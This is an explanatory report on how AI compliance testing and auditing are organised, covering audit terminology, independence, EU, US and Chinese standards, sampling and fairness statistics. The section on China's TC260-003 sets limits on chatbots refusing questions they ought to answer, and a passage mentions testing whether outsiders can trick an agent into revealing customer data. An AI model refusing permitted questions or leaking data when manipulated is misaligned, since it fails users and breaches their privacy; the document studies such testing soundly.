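# Compliance testing and auditing of AI systems: how the work is organised, supervised and staffed

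## What AI compliance testing and auditing involve

AI compliance testing and auditing is the work of checking whether AI systems, and the companies and public bodies that build or use them, meet written requirements. These requirements may come from a statute, a technical standard, a contract or a company's own published safety policy. The systems range from software that ranks job applicants or reads medical scans to the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding agents. Outside examiners have checked makers of aircraft and medical devices for decades, but most of this work is new for AI, and much of it is still voluntary.

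People often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to expose its faults), "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Washington nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology. A client who orders "red-teaming" without saying what it is for can easily get the wrong kind. A red team looking for unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of people with the freedom to explore, while one checking a single safeguard may need specialists and a fixed protocol.

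### Tests, audits and certificates

A *test* measures an AI system's behaviour. The tester gives the system inputs and records how it responds, for example how often a face-matching program confuses two people or how often a chatbot gives instructions for making a weapon. The result is a number or a description, which is not by itself a pass or a fail.

In an *audit*, the auditor gathers evidence, which may include test results, records, logs and interviews, and judges it against *audit criteria*, the written requirements that apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the underlying work into verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming a particular claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training, while evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it.

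A tester might find that a hiring tool passes 40 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants. Before reaching a conclusion, an auditor also needs a rule about how large a gap is tolerable and some reason to believe that the employer handed over all the data.

*Inspection* means examining a thing or place directly. An inspector might visit the server room that holds a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) and check whether the locks and access logs match the company's description. Audits often include some inspection.

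*Conformity assessment* is the umbrella term for any procedure used to show that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. *Certification* is a third party's written statement that the requirements are met, usually valid for a limited time. *Accreditation* is formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial, so an accreditor assesses the auditor or certifier and does not need to examine the hiring tool.

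In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) take three conditions for an audit from aerospace: the auditors are independent and external; they follow a systematic, traceable process under a standard or certification framework; and they test at the level of the requirement, so a requirement on the whole aircraft calls for a test of the whole aircraft. They report that AI audits often lack this independence. They began with 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept the 58 that dealt with how the parts of a system work together. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one.

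### Who does the checking

In a *first-party* check, an organisation examines itself, for example when a developer's safety team tests a model before release. In a *second-party* check, a customer examines a supplier, for example when a hospital tries out diagnostic software before buying it. A *third-party auditor* is not part of the *auditee* (the company or public body being examined) or any of its customers.

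An audit can be third-party without being fully independent. Bogen grades independence by who controls which systems are examined, which questions the examiner may ask, and whether the findings are published. Self-assessment ranks low, though it is useful because insiders have the best access and leave a paper trail for later examiners. A credible outsider with no great stake in the result ranks in the middle. Examiners rank high only if nobody restricts the scope of their work or how they describe the findings. An audit firm whose contract limits what it may examine or publish would not rank high, however honest its staff.

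Audits also differ in how much confidence they give, which is graded as an *assurance level*. The level depends on the auditor's access, the scope of the work and how far the auditor had to take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for the most capable AI systems. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best practice of early 2026 at level one and recommend level two as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judge levels three and four not yet feasible, which would mean that no audit available at the time could rule out serious deception.

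### What the examiner examines

The narrowest examinations cover *a single system in use*. Under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for example, an independent auditor compares how often a tool selects candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups. The finding applies to that tool and that data, not to the employer's other software.

A *management system* is the set of policies, assigned duties and record-keeping by which an organisation controls its own work. Medical-device makers run theirs under the international standard ISO 13485, which Davis and colleagues note involves audits of the suppliers of device components. The auditor checks whether staff follow the procedures, whether somebody investigates complaints, and who approves changes. A firm with a mediocre product can pass because the auditor is judging these routines.

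The broadest audits cover *a whole company's safety practices*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require a yearly audit of this kind from every *large frontier developer*, meaning a developer that has annual revenue above $500 million and develops models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The argument for this scope is that harm can begin with a model the company never releases. Thieves may steal the weights, staff may put the model to risky use inside the company, or executives may overrule a warning. Testing only the public product will miss all of this. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an "abstraction error", which means treating one part as the whole because that part can be examined.

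Some evidence suggests that the mistake of assessing only the model is common. Davis and colleagues cite a count by Rismani and others in which more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model alone and only 3 per cent targeted the full system. A bank or a hospital uses a model with its own data, software and staff, so a good score for the model is weak evidence of how the whole system will behave.

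### From the rule to the public

A legislature or ministry writes the rule, generally in broad terms, such as that a system must be accurate or that a company must manage catastrophic risk. Nobody can yet check compliance with a rule this broad, so standard-setters, mostly committees of engineers and other specialists, turn it into criteria by deciding what to measure, which records to keep and what counts as a failure. The European Union gives their work legal weight through the *harmonised standard*, a type of European technical standard. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply.

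The accreditor checks whether firms that want to apply those criteria have the necessary skills and whether they have ties to the companies they would examine. A firm that satisfies the accreditor receives recognition that it can show to clients and regulators. Under EU product law, a member state goes further and designates *notified bodies*, usually private certifiers, which may assess products under that law.

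The auditor then gives the auditee a report or a certificate. The auditee is supposed to fix the problems the auditor found, and it passes the document, often with confidential parts blacked out, to the regulator and to customers. The regulator can consider it alongside other evidence, such as accident reports, complaints and the results of *market surveillance* (checks by a public authority on products already in use or on sale). The provider must also keep checking how the system performs after release, which is known as *post-market monitoring*. If the evidence is bad enough, the regulator can order changes or seek a penalty. The public usually sees only a summary, a mark on a product or an entry in a register.

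The accreditor decides who may become an auditor. A separate *auditor oversight body* inspects practising auditors and can discipline or exclude those who do the job badly.

Existing regimes do not always specify who accredits auditors or which standards apply. The Illinois legislators asked for an auditor with "demonstrated competence" who follows "generally accepted auditing standards", but the audit clause names neither an accreditor nor a particular standard. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors as still at an early stage. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. An auditor without settled criteria has to write some or borrow the auditee's, and either makes it uncomfortable to disagree with the auditee when necessary.

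### Why use outsiders at all

The most obvious reason is that the people inside a company who judge whether a model is safe enough have a conflict of interest, because their employer wants to sell it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Even without pressure, members of a close-knit team can talk each other out of their doubts.

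Much of the evidence used in an audit is confidential because publishing it could cause harm. A full account of a company's security would help a thief, and a full account of how a model could be misused to build a weapon would help someone trying to build one. An auditor can read such material under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusions. Most customers, investors and insurers could not interpret the raw evidence themselves, and one competent examination can serve all of them. An auditor who has worked at several companies may also recognise a weakness that a single company's staff have stopped noticing.

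There is some evidence that outside examiners find problems in AI systems, but it is narrow. Brundage and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose testers found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. Both are government bodies, so the example supports outside examination in general more than private auditing for a fee. The paper is also open advocacy, and some of its authors work at organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research.

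The main objection to auditing is that it can lend credibility to an unsafe product. A buyer who sees a certificate may conclude that the product is safe, when the auditor concluded only that one version met certain requirements, on the evidence available. Brundage and colleagues say that a developer that passes can gain an edge in winning contracts and perhaps evidence of reasonable care if a case comes to court. A shallow audit may provide much of that benefit for less money than a thorough one. They argue that without audits, careless developers can make the same claims as careful ones at lower cost, which seems correct. But if buyers cannot tell a thorough audit from a shallow one, careless developers can still do this by choosing shallow audits. Brundage and colleagues warn against auditing that turns into "a checkbox exercise".

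Aviation shows that a mature system can fail in this way. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft, a certified type, crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues attribute the crashes largely to failures of integration: updated control software went into service without adequate review, and pilots were not properly trained to counter its errors. Audits of exactly this kind of integration are mandatory in aviation. The crashes are good evidence that a certified system can still be unsafe, but Davis and colleagues stress that such accidents are rare in aviation, so they are poor evidence that certification is worthless.

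AI auditors start from a weaker position than aviation auditors. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and reports little agreement on what the key risks are. AI systems also change so often that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

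Auditors can partly address this objection by stating the version examined, the scope and the assurance level. Bogen also recommends that evaluators define what result would cause concern before they run the test. These steps help a reader who studies the report, but they do much less for a job applicant who learns only that the employer's software has been audited. The objection therefore applies most strongly to a certificate alone, and less to a report in which auditors list what went wrong and what they were not allowed to see.

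### Who must undergo a check, as of December 2026

Of the AI-specific arrangements in the table, only New York City's already requires an independent audit. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. California's new law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary scheme of "independent verification organizations", according to the California State Senate. Six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But those auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

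| Where | Who | What | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Conformity assessment, by a notified body in some cases and by the provider itself in most others | December 2, 2027; August 2, 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law |
| New York City | Employers and employment agencies that screen candidates with automated tools | Independent bias audit no more than a year before use | Enforced since July 5, 2023 |
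| Illinois | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audit | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, if later |
| California | Nobody; participation is voluntary | Assessment by an independent verification organisation | January 1, 2027 |
| US companies' pledge | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Hiring of an external auditor (voluntary) | By December 31, 2026 |

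## Standards an auditor can check against

If a statute requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", an auditor can test compliance only after someone has specified the task, the data, the formula for calculating accuracy, and the minimum acceptable score.

### From "appropriate accuracy" to a pass or a fail

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems (those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights) to design them to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Providers must also state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Act gives no figure for accuracy. A single figure would be hard to set because the same article applies to software that ranks job applicants and software that helps to run a power grid.

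The next step is a standardisation request, in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards. The current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects, of which accuracy is the sixth. It defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform its intended task, as distinct from "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible metric. The standards must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their metrics and levels in light of the risks. Where justified, the standards should also supply metrics for particular kinds of system. In most cases, then, providers will still choose the accuracy level, but under rules about how to choose and measure it.

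JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. One of its drafts, prEN 18281 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), covers computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. It defines about forty evaluation methods and matches them to tasks.

Suppose a program draws a box around each suspected fracture on an X-ray, and a tester compares its boxes with those of radiologists. As the drafters point out, the tester has to settle how to match the two sets of boxes before calculating any score. A common rule uses *intersection over union*, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. The tester might count a match when this ratio is at least 0.5. If the images contain 1,000 fractures and the program draws 1,200 boxes, of which 900 match, then:

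- recall (the share of real fractures found) = 900 / 1,000 = 0.90
- precision (the share of boxes that are right) = 900 / 1,200 = 0.75
- F1 (which combines the two) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

If the tester requires an overlap of 0.75 instead, perhaps only 780 boxes match. Recall falls to 0.78, precision to 0.65 and F1 to about 0.71, although neither the program nor the images have changed. A provider that declared an F1 of 0.80 would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. A standard that fixes the matching rule therefore makes a declared score much easier to check, even if it sets no pass mark.

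Article 9 of the Act requires the provider, as part of its risk management, to set metrics and thresholds in advance and test the system against them. The newsletter article *What Article 15 actually asks for* (EU AI Regulation Decoded) gives "F1 = 0.91 on the intended-purpose evaluation set" as an example of a usable declaration. Once that figure is in the instructions for use, a market surveillance authority can test the system against it, which it could not do with a promise of "high accuracy". Any later decline is then a documented departure from the provider's own claim.

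For the last step, evidence, the newsletter recommends that every test record identify the system and version, the date, who ran the test, the method, the findings, the decision about any problems, and a named person who accepted the remaining risk. With such a record, an auditor can determine whether the program reached 0.91. Whether 0.91 was appropriate for finding fractures is still a matter of judgement. The auditor can check that the provider weighed the consequences of a missed fracture before running the test, but another reasonable auditor might have wanted 0.95.

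### Where the European standards stand

The first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286, took effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. It covers quality management systems, the subject of Article 17. An auditor can use it to check how a provider organises and documents its accuracy testing, but not to decide how accurate the fracture program should be.

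Most of the other main standards were still drafts in mid-2026. In July, a Luxembourg government list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), showed 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 under development. The published documents it highlighted were EN 18286, three technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists. The table draws on the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), iTeh Standards' catalogue entries *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*, and a German project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. During an "enquiry", national standards bodies and other interested parties comment on a draft.

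| Subject | Document | Latest step on record |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Harmonised standard since October 14, 2026 |
| Evaluation of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Enquiry draft, March 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from May 7, 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from May 28, 2026 |
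| Accuracy in general | prEN 18229-4 | Project began on August 4, 2026 |

The general standard on accuracy, which an auditor would most want for Article 15, is the newest project in the table. JTC 21 previously combined accuracy with robustness in another part of the same series. DIN still lists it as "Accuracy and robustness", although the part's abstract now describes a standard on transparency.

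The Commission's first request caused part of the delay. The Commission issued it in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, so the committee started work from the proposed text of the Act. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays, and the Commission accepted that the subject was "technically complex and novel". Its replacement request of June 23, 2025 set a deadline of August 31, 2025, only ten weeks later. A European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission had wanted standards on ten subjects in little more than two years, so the timetable seems to have caused at least as much of the delay as the committee did.

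The two organisations then took unusual steps to speed up the work. On September 30, 2025 their technical board stopped registering new AI projects outside the Commission's request, according to a trade union bulletin, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). In October the board allowed the committee to skip the final formal vote on a draft that had passed its enquiry. If the committee does so, it will deal with the enquiry comments only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Auditors may therefore spend the first few years applying a text with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The organisations also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus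 and have serious unintended consequences.

Consensus matters because these committees make choices that a legislature would otherwise make, such as which errors count. On November 27, 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) cited the missing standards as one reason for proposing to delay the high-risk duties, which the EU has since postponed.

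### Working without a settled standard

In the meantime, who assesses a system depends on its type. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain that a provider of biometric systems may assess its own systems only if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them, common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. A provider of hiring or education software assesses its own systems in either case. Without standards, a face-recognition company must therefore go to an outside examiner, who still has to work out what "appropriate" means, while a hiring-software company has to work that out itself from the legal text.

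International standards could fill some of the gap. The computer-vision draft relies on an ISO/IEC document about measuring classification performance. But the European Commission told CEN and CENELEC to base harmonised standards on international ones only where these fit the Act's definitions, aims and requirements. An auditor who uses an ISO standard therefore cannot assume that a system meeting it complies with the Act.

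The remaining option is for auditors to write their own criteria. The accounting profession already has rules for this in ISAE 3000, its international standard for assurance work on anything other than historical financial information. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, explains that the standard allows criteria developed for a single engagement if they are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A criterion that selection rates for different groups stay within a defined tolerance, measured by a named method, can meet these requirements, whereas "the system is fair" does not.

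Brown, whose firm BABL AI sells audits of this kind, sees the EU's Digital Services Act as a trial run. The Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation algorithms. Brown says the large accountancy firms could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk management process. He says they struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because there were hardly any criteria for that and each firm wrote its own from the text of the law. He is one practitioner with a commercial interest in the ISAE 3000 approach, but his account fits what one would expect from the European drafts. If each firm writes its own criteria, readers cannot compare two platforms' results, and a platform can choose the firm with the easiest criteria.

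### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Senior management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff must assess risks to the organisation and the effects of its AI systems on people and society, keep records, carry out internal audits and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and the reporting of concerns. The organisation decides which apply and justifies leaving out the rest.

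An auditor can check all of this from documents and interviews. But the standard contains no maximum error rate or limit on bias, and the organisation sets its own risk tolerance.

This is why critics say that a buyer learns little about a product from its maker's management-system certificate. Brown writes that an organisation can have excellent governance documents "and still deploy a hiring model that produces biased outputs." The critics are right about what the certificate proves. A hospital that chose the fracture program because its maker held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not know how many fractures the program misses.

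The best argument for auditing management systems is that product tests can miss later drops in performance. prEN 18281 states that its metrics are measurements at one point in time and do not by themselves guarantee stable performance in other conditions. A hospital may buy a new scanner, or the maker may update the model. Whether anyone then notices a drop in recall depends on the routines that a management-system auditor examines. A good auditor can also follow a failed test through the records to see whether the company fixed the fault or quietly changed the threshold.

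That reply justifies using process criteria alongside product criteria, but not instead of them. EU lawmakers took a similar view of biometric systems. Jacobs and colleagues note that when a notified body is involved, it assesses both the provider's quality management system and the system's technical documentation.

### Putting numbers on the product

China has gone furthest in the other direction. Its national standard for the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. The figures in TC260-003 illustrate the approach.

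Under TC260-003, a chatbot provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, which range from subversion of state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. For a manual check, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it ought to answer. The second limit stops a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. For training data, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.

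A numerical pass mark is easy to check because nobody needs to debate the word "appropriate", which helps an official who has to process many applications. But a service can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, and the pass rate is the same whether those answers are mild insults or usable recipes for poison. The provider writes the question bank and may carry out the assessment itself. The list of risks also begins with violations of "core socialist values", so a high score partly measures political obedience.

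Numerical criteria work well for harms that people can define and count, such as missed fractures or mismatched faces. They work poorly for rare catastrophes, because a model could pass thousands of test questions and still do something disastrous once. For those risks, an auditor has to rely more on process: whether the developer looked for the danger, who had the authority to stop the release, and what happened when a test went badly.

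### Private standards

Some standards come from private companies rather than governments or international committees. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also arranges insurance for such agents. AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) have announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2 examinations (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

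In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a service company's controls over security and, if the client wishes, other areas such as confidentiality and privacy. Business customers in the United States routinely ask their software suppliers for these reports. A SOC 2 report might confirm that only authorised staff can change an agent's settings, but it does not measure how often an outsider can trick the agent into revealing customer data. AIUC-1 adds technical tests of the agent, repeated every quarter. Together, the two cover both process and product criteria, and the retesting happens far more often than European committees revise a standard.

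One advantage of this model is that an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to want tests that predict them. But a private standard-setter also gains when more companies adopt its standard, and it can attract them by making the standard easier to meet. Passing also creates no presumption of compliance with the EU Act. Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, calls the offering promising but says that better methods cannot make up for assessors who lack expertise or independence.

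### Auditing a developer against its own promises

For the most capable general-purpose models, the most detailed criteria are often the developer's own. In a safety framework, a developer names the dangerous capabilities it will look for, the point at which it will treat a model as having them, and the safeguards it will then apply. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a "High" threshold for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

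An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether the right people reviewed the results, and whether the safeguards were working on the day of release. But "meaningful" help is as vague as "appropriate" accuracy, and in this case the company being audited decides what the word means. The company can also change its promise. In the same document, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

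Auditing developers only against their own promises could reward weak promises. Suppose one developer promises an outside test of every model before release and misses one, while another promises "testing as appropriate" and does very little. The auditor would have to report a violation by the first and pass the second. After a year or two of such reports, lawyers would advise developers to promise less.

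ISAE 3000, an accountants' standard, partly addresses this problem by requiring that the criteria a client supplies be suitable. A promise of "testing as appropriate" is neither complete nor reliable enough to support a conclusion, so the auditor should refuse to give one. The auditor can also print each promise next to the finding, so that customers see how little the second company promised. An audit against weak promises still reveals when a company breaks them, which outsiders might not otherwise discover.

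This works better for vague promises than for precise but modest ones. A developer could promise a single afternoon of testing for each model, keep that promise and receive a clean report. The auditor could object that the promise omits most of what readers care about, but this would be a personal opinion set against the client's published policy. To fail that developer with authority, the auditor needs a minimum set by someone else, such as a statute or standard that lists the dangers every framework must cover and the least testing allowed for each.

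## Testing a system in use

Once the criteria exist, a tester can test whether a system meets them. The procedure is much the same for a hiring tool as for a bank's chatbot. The tester specifies the system and its version, chooses the population of cases that the result should cover, draws a sample, runs the system on it, scores the outputs, calculates the uncertainty and compares the score with the pass mark. A mistake at any step can invalidate the score, and a reader who sees only the score cannot detect it.

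### Defining the system and the cases

The test record should list every component of the system, with its version and settings, because a description such as "the hiring tool" is too vague. An employer might combine a language model from one company, written instructions from another, a filter that discards incomplete applications and a cut-off score of its own. A test of the model alone would miss a filter that discards more women than men. In the audits they reviewed, Davis and colleagues found that testers look for such problems in three places: between the components of a system, between the system and its surroundings, and between one system and another.

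Testers should access the system the way its users do, with the same filters, tools and stored conversations, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). But the test must not disturb live services. To test an agent that issues refunds, for example, testers need a realistic imitation of the payment system, because a test on the real one would move real money.

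Testers then define a specific population, such as "everyone who applied for a warehouse job between July and December" rather than "typical applicants". The choice matters because results transfer poorly between contexts. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) notes that a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) measures outputs in certain contexts and may not predict behaviour in others.

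In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose that every record an audit relies on should state its population, what the examiner excluded and why, and whether the observation ran to completion. They describe a survey of web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at the same size because the measuring instrument had a limit. The records were authentic but covered only the beginning of each page. An employer who exports the first 10,000 rows of a log could make the same mistake without noticing.

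A random sample of the population protects against choosing cases that make the system look good, but it can still include too few people from small groups. If 5 per cent of applicants are over 60, a random sample of 400 will contain about 20 of them, too few to say much about how the system treats that group. The tester can deliberately sample more of them and then give each one less weight in the overall score.

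### Live logs, constructed cases and undercover users

Live logs record what people ask and how the system responds, so they are the best source for how often something happens. But they contain only what has already happened, and they rarely include the right answer. A log may record that a hiring tool rejected an applicant, but not whether she would have been good at the job. Someone who gave up halfway through the form may not appear at all. The auditee holds the logs and may have to remove personal details before sharing them, and some applications don't store enough detail for the logs to be useful.

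Constructed test cases fill some of these gaps. Experts write them, or software generates them from a few real examples, and each case can come with a correct answer. Testers can include emergencies that occur once in ten years. They can also change one detail at a time. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls this perturbation testing. If a CV gets a different result when "male" becomes "female", the tool is responding to something it should ignore. Testers also need to vary indirect clues, such as "completed National Service", which in Singapore suggests that the applicant is a male citizen.

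Constructed cases miss whatever their writers failed to imagine. They are also a poor guide to how often the system fails in use. If 50 of 500 carefully written attacks succeed, the tester has found 50 ways to break the system, but has not shown that 10 per cent of users will see it break.

An undercover tester opens an ordinary account or submits an invented application without telling the auditee. This tests the whole service, including any human who overrules the software, and the auditee cannot prepare for it. However, the method is slow and yields few cases. The tester sees the decision but not its cause, and invented applications take up real recruiters' time and may need legal permission. Undercover testing is most useful as a check on the other two methods. If its results differ sharply from those in the auditee's test environment, the auditor should find out why before relying on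 either.

### Running, scoring and the pass mark

A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so one run is not enough. IMDA recommends repeating at least a representative part of the test. If the results vary widely between runs, the average means little until somebody fixes the inconsistency.

A paragraph is harder to score than an answer such as "yes" or "C". One method is to split the paragraph into separate claims. Suppose a medical summary makes 10 claims, and 9 of them match facts in a doctor's reference summary, which contains 12 facts. Precision is 9/10, or 0.90, and completeness is 9/12, or 0.75. Neither figure reflects how much each fact matters. A summary of a colonoscopy report might be useless if it left out the number of polyps.

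Testers often have a second AI model grade the answers because human graders are expensive. These AI judges can favour longer answers, contradict themselves between runs and share the faults of the system they grade. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. Human experts therefore need to grade part of the sample and compare their grades with those of the AI judges.

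Like Bogen, IMDA advises setting the pass mark before the test. Any later change needs evidence and a written reason. For the most serious failures, such as illegal content, IMDA's guide recommends allowing no failures on the known test cases. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95 per cent safe responses, but a single failure in a high-stakes category calls for investigation whatever the overall score. This avoids the main weakness of a single average such as China's 90 per cent, which is that it does not reflect how serious each failure is.

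### A worked example: the impact ratio

The *impact ratio* compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. It is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a hiring tool selects 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women:

- selection rate for men = 120 / 400 = 0.30
- selection rate for women = 66 / 300 = 0.22
- impact ratio = 0.22 / 0.30 ≈ 0.73

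Under the *four-fifths rule*, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 suggests that a selection method may be harming a group. This tool falls short. But the numbers are small, and if it had selected just six more women the ratio would have been exactly 0.80. A *confidence interval* shows how much chance could matter. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio:

- standard error = √(1/66 − 1/300 + 1/120 − 1/400) ≈ 0.133
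- 95% interval = exp(ln 0.733 ± 1.96 × 0.133) ≈ 0.57 to 0.95

If only these 700 applicants were of interest, the ratio would be 0.73, with no sampling error. The interval matters when the auditor wants to generalise to similar applicants. It excludes 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap between men and women. But it includes 0.80, so the auditor cannot be confident that the tool's underlying ratio is below that threshold. With the same selection rates, the auditor would need about 6,300 applicants, nine times as many, to bring the top of the interval just under 0.80.

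The tool therefore fails if the employer must show that the ratio is at least 0.80, but passes if a regulator must show that it is below 0.80. A criterion of "at least 0.80" alone does not specify who has the burden of proof, so an auditor who wants to please the client can choose the interpretation that lets the tool pass.

The impact ratio also does not account for who was qualified. Suppose 160 of the men and 90 of the women were qualified, and the tool selected 96 of those men and 54 of those women. Qualified men and women then had the same 60 per cent chance of being selected, although the ratio is still 0.73. Among unqualified applicants, however, the tool selected 24 of the 240 men (10 per cent) and only 12 of the 210 women (about 6 per cent). An auditor could call this tool fair or unfair, depending on the measure. IMDA lists ten such measures and cites a theorem showing that no system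 can do best on all of them at once. Someone also has to decide who counts as qualified, and that person may be biased too.

The four-fifths rule, which comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, has lost much of its official backing in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the Guidelines from its own rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

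The 0.80 threshold has lost some of its authority as a pass mark, but employers still have reasons to calculate the ratio. New York City's hiring-tool law requires it, and experts told Maurer (2026, *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*) that employers should not take the federal change as permission to stop checking.

### How many clean results show that a failure is rare?

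The second example is a chatbot that must almost never reveal a customer's private data. The tester runs many cases and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *p*, the tester needs enough cases to push this chance down to 5 per cent:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
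- *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, *n* is 2,995, or about 3,000. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean results rule out rates above roughly 3/*n*, so 300 clean results rule out a rate much above 1 in 100. A service with 50,000 conversations a day could still be leaking data 500 times a day after passing that test.

Professional AI testers can get this calculation wrong. In a guest essay in the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI wrote that detecting a 0.01 per cent failure rate with 99.99 per cent confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. IMDA's guide repeats the figure. The formula gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the tester has only a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

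The formula also assumes that the AI judge is reliable. If the judge detects only half of the leaks, the tester needs about 6,000 clean results instead of 3,000.

Independence is harder to achieve. Testers often write a hundred questions and have software produce thirty rewordings of each, which makes 3,000 cases. If the chatbot handles one wording safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so the rewordings add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this with an *effective sample size*, a formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander apply to panels of AI auditors. For groups of *m* related cases with correlation *ρ*, it is:

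- effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

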